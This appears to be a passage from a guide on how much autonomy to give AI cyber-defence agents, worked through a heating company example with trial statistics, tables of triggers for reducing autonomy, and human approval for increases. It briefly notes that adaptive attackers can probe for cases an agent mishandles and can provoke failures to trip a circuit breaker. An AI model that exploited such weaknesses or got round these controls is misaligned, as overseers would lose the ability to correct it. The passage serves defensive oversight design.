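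Operators should also check which runs an experiment left out and what advantages it gave the defender. *PocketAgents* (2026) reports that its agents made their first block 26 to 76 seconds after the language model received its first prompt. But only 18 of the 36 attempted runs counted, partly because the researchers excluded runs where the model's provider returned no usable answer. Excluding those runs is reasonable when comparing models, but in a plant an agent that doesn't answer has failed. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), the defender had full documentation of the network and, on one platform, a 30-minute head start on the attacker. An operator can supply the documentation, but the defender is unlikely to have a head start in a real attack.

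### The British government's pilot

In 2026 nine British government organisations spent a month using frontier AI models to search their public code for vulnerabilities. According to the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, the search produced 407 findings for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 each, not counting staff time. Some of the weaknesses were serious, including one that would have let an outsider run code on a government system by posting a specially written comment. The organisations fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited them.

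A defence agent responding to a live attack has to judge incomplete evidence while an intruder is moving, and its mistake may cut off a working machine before anyone can check. Finding software flaws is different because the code does not change while people examine it, and a false finding wastes a reviewer's time but does not stop a service. In one team, a person checked every line of the AI's results before passing them on.

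Finding weaknesses cheaply may still reduce the number of attacks that need a response. The pilot's next phase will extend the search to private code but will not include live defence.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the heating company's agent isolates 300 office laptops without a harmful result. As with the water utility's 300 blocked addresses, the true rate of harmful actions, p, could still be about 1 percent. That is the highest rate allowed at 95 percent confidence, which the company finds by setting the chance of a clean record, (1 − p)^300, equal to 0.05:

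p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

A useful shortcut is to divide three by the number of clean trials.

| Clean trials | Highest harmful rate still allowed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% |

If one of the 300 actions had been harmful, the limit would rise to about 1.6 percent.

A 1 percent rate may be tolerable for laptops but far too high for the heat-control server, and the company would find it very hard to prove a lower one. If the server produces two suspicious alerts a month, 300 trials would take more than twelve years. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends working out beforehand how many trials are needed. If an action happens too rarely to reach that number, its record cannot justify more autonomy, even if every result so far has been good.

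The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If malware spreads through the office and the agent isolates 50 laptops in an hour, all 50 decisions may rest on the same evidence, in which case they are closer to one trial than to 50.

An attacker who adapts weakens the inference further, because they can look for the one situation the agent handles badly and then repeat it. A 1 percent rate of harm in ordinary use could approach 100 percent once the attacker finds that situation. Even without such a search, the attacker's strategy affected Nyberg and colleagues' results more than any other factor they varied.

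Unusual plant conditions cause a similar problem. Suppose 290 of the 300 trials took place in ordinary weather and ten during a hard frost. Even if all ten frost trials were clean, the harmful rate in frost could still be as high as about 26 percent. The company may have no trials at all for a night when one boiler is out of service, which is when an unnecessary isolation could do the most damage.

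One response is to limit autonomy to the conditions the tests covered. Makers of self-driving cars do this with an operational design domain, which sets out the roads, weather and other conditions in which the car may drive itself. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) adapts the idea to defence agents. The heating company could let its agent isolate a machine only when every boiler is running and the temperature is above 5°C. Outside those limits, the agent would have to ask for permission.

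### When to lower autonomy or test again

The evidence that justified an agent's autonomy can go out of date even if the agent has done nothing wrong. The company should therefore decide in advance which events will reduce the agent's autonomy and what must happen before the agent regains it.

| Event | Immediate response | Before restoring autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The agent only recommends actions | Repeat the replay and simulated attacks, then run in shadow |
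| Network change | The agent asks before acting on affected systems | Check dependencies again and test isolation |
| Near miss | The agent asks before taking that action on similar systems | Find the cause and add the case to the replay tests |
| Higher system rating | The stricter permissions apply at once | Gather evidence suited to the new rating |

A new model version needs new tests because the 300 clean trials were run on the old one. The company can save time by replaying the same cases through both versions and examining those where they disagree. This won't reveal a mistake that appears only in a new kind of case, so the new version should still run in shadow mode for a while. If the new version fixes a security flaw in the agent, the company may have to install it before testing finishes, but can keep the agent's autonomy low until then.

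The company's contract should require the vendor to give notice of changes to the model. The company should also run a small fixed set of test cases every day, in case the vendor changes the model without notice. A sudden change in the answers would be a reason to investigate.

A near miss is a mistake that could have caused harm but did not. Suppose the agent wrongly isolates the heat-control server on a mild afternoon, and a technician happens to reconnect it before any home gets cold. The 300-trial calculation does not count this action as harmful, but the same mistake in a frost could be serious. A refused request can also be a near miss, because an agent that asks to isolate a healthy server has made a bad decision even if an engineer stops it.

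If a hospital joins the heating network, the agent may need stricter permissions on the heat-control server that day. Lowering a rating is less urgent, and someone should review the evidence before giving the agent more freedom.

One mistake on a low-rated system is not always a reason to reduce the agent's autonomy. If the agent isolates 40 laptops a month and 1 percent of its isolations are harmful, the company should expect a harmful one about every two and a half months. Three in one month would be a reason to reduce autonomy, because at that rate it would happen by chance less than 1 percent of the time. On a critical system, the company should reduce autonomy after a single harmful action.

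*The Digital Apprentice* makes reductions in an agent's autonomy automatic but requires a person to approve increases. This is sensible because an unnecessary reduction is usually easier to correct than a harmful action. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), which describes agents that repair large computer networks, adds a general circuit breaker that can return every agent to giving advice if failures rise across all kinds of action.

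An attacker could exploit that arrangement by provoking enough mistakes to turn off the automatic defence. At night, there might then be nobody to act on the agent's advice. The heating company should therefore let the agent keep a few well-tested actions, such as blocking a known malicious address, unless those actions are the ones going wrong. It should also treat a sudden rise in failures as a possible attack and call the duty engineer.

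### Whether success on minor systems carries over

Gradual expansion makes sense only if an agent's good results on minor systems help predict its performance on more important ones. But laptops and heat-control servers run different software and produce different alerts, and an attacker is likely to put more effort into deceiving the agent about the server. Isolating the server by mistake also affects heating, which laptop trials cannot test.

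Some evidence from laptops does carry over to the server. A year of isolating laptops can show whether the firewall ends each isolation on time, whether the logs are complete and whether the engineer on call answers the phone. The company will need all of these to work if the agent ever acts on the server. Boboila and colleagues moved their system unchanged from the power network to the water tank's network, where it contained the one attack they tried. But both networks used similar office systems, and the fixed rules also contained that attack.

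*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* does not let evidence from one class of action count towards another. This rule seems right for evidence about the agent's judgement, but too strict for evidence about shared equipment such as the firewall timer. Poor results also carry over more readily than good ones. An agent that mistakes a maintenance tool for malware on a laptop may well do the same on the control network, so testing on minor systems can at least reveal a bad agent where its mistakes do less harm.

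The heating company should test the agent's judgement separately from the safety of disconnecting the server. It can test the judgement by running the agent in shadow mode on the real server and staging attacks on a copy. To test the disconnection, engineers can disconnect the real server themselves for 20 minutes in mild weather, with crews standing by at the boilers, and measure how quickly the water cools. They can then repeat the test on a colder day.

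If the homes stay warm, a mistaken 20-minute isolation would do little harm, so the company can accept more uncertainty about the agent's judgement in the conditions it tested. The agent should keep asking permission before any isolation with no time limit, even after thousands of successful laptop isolations.
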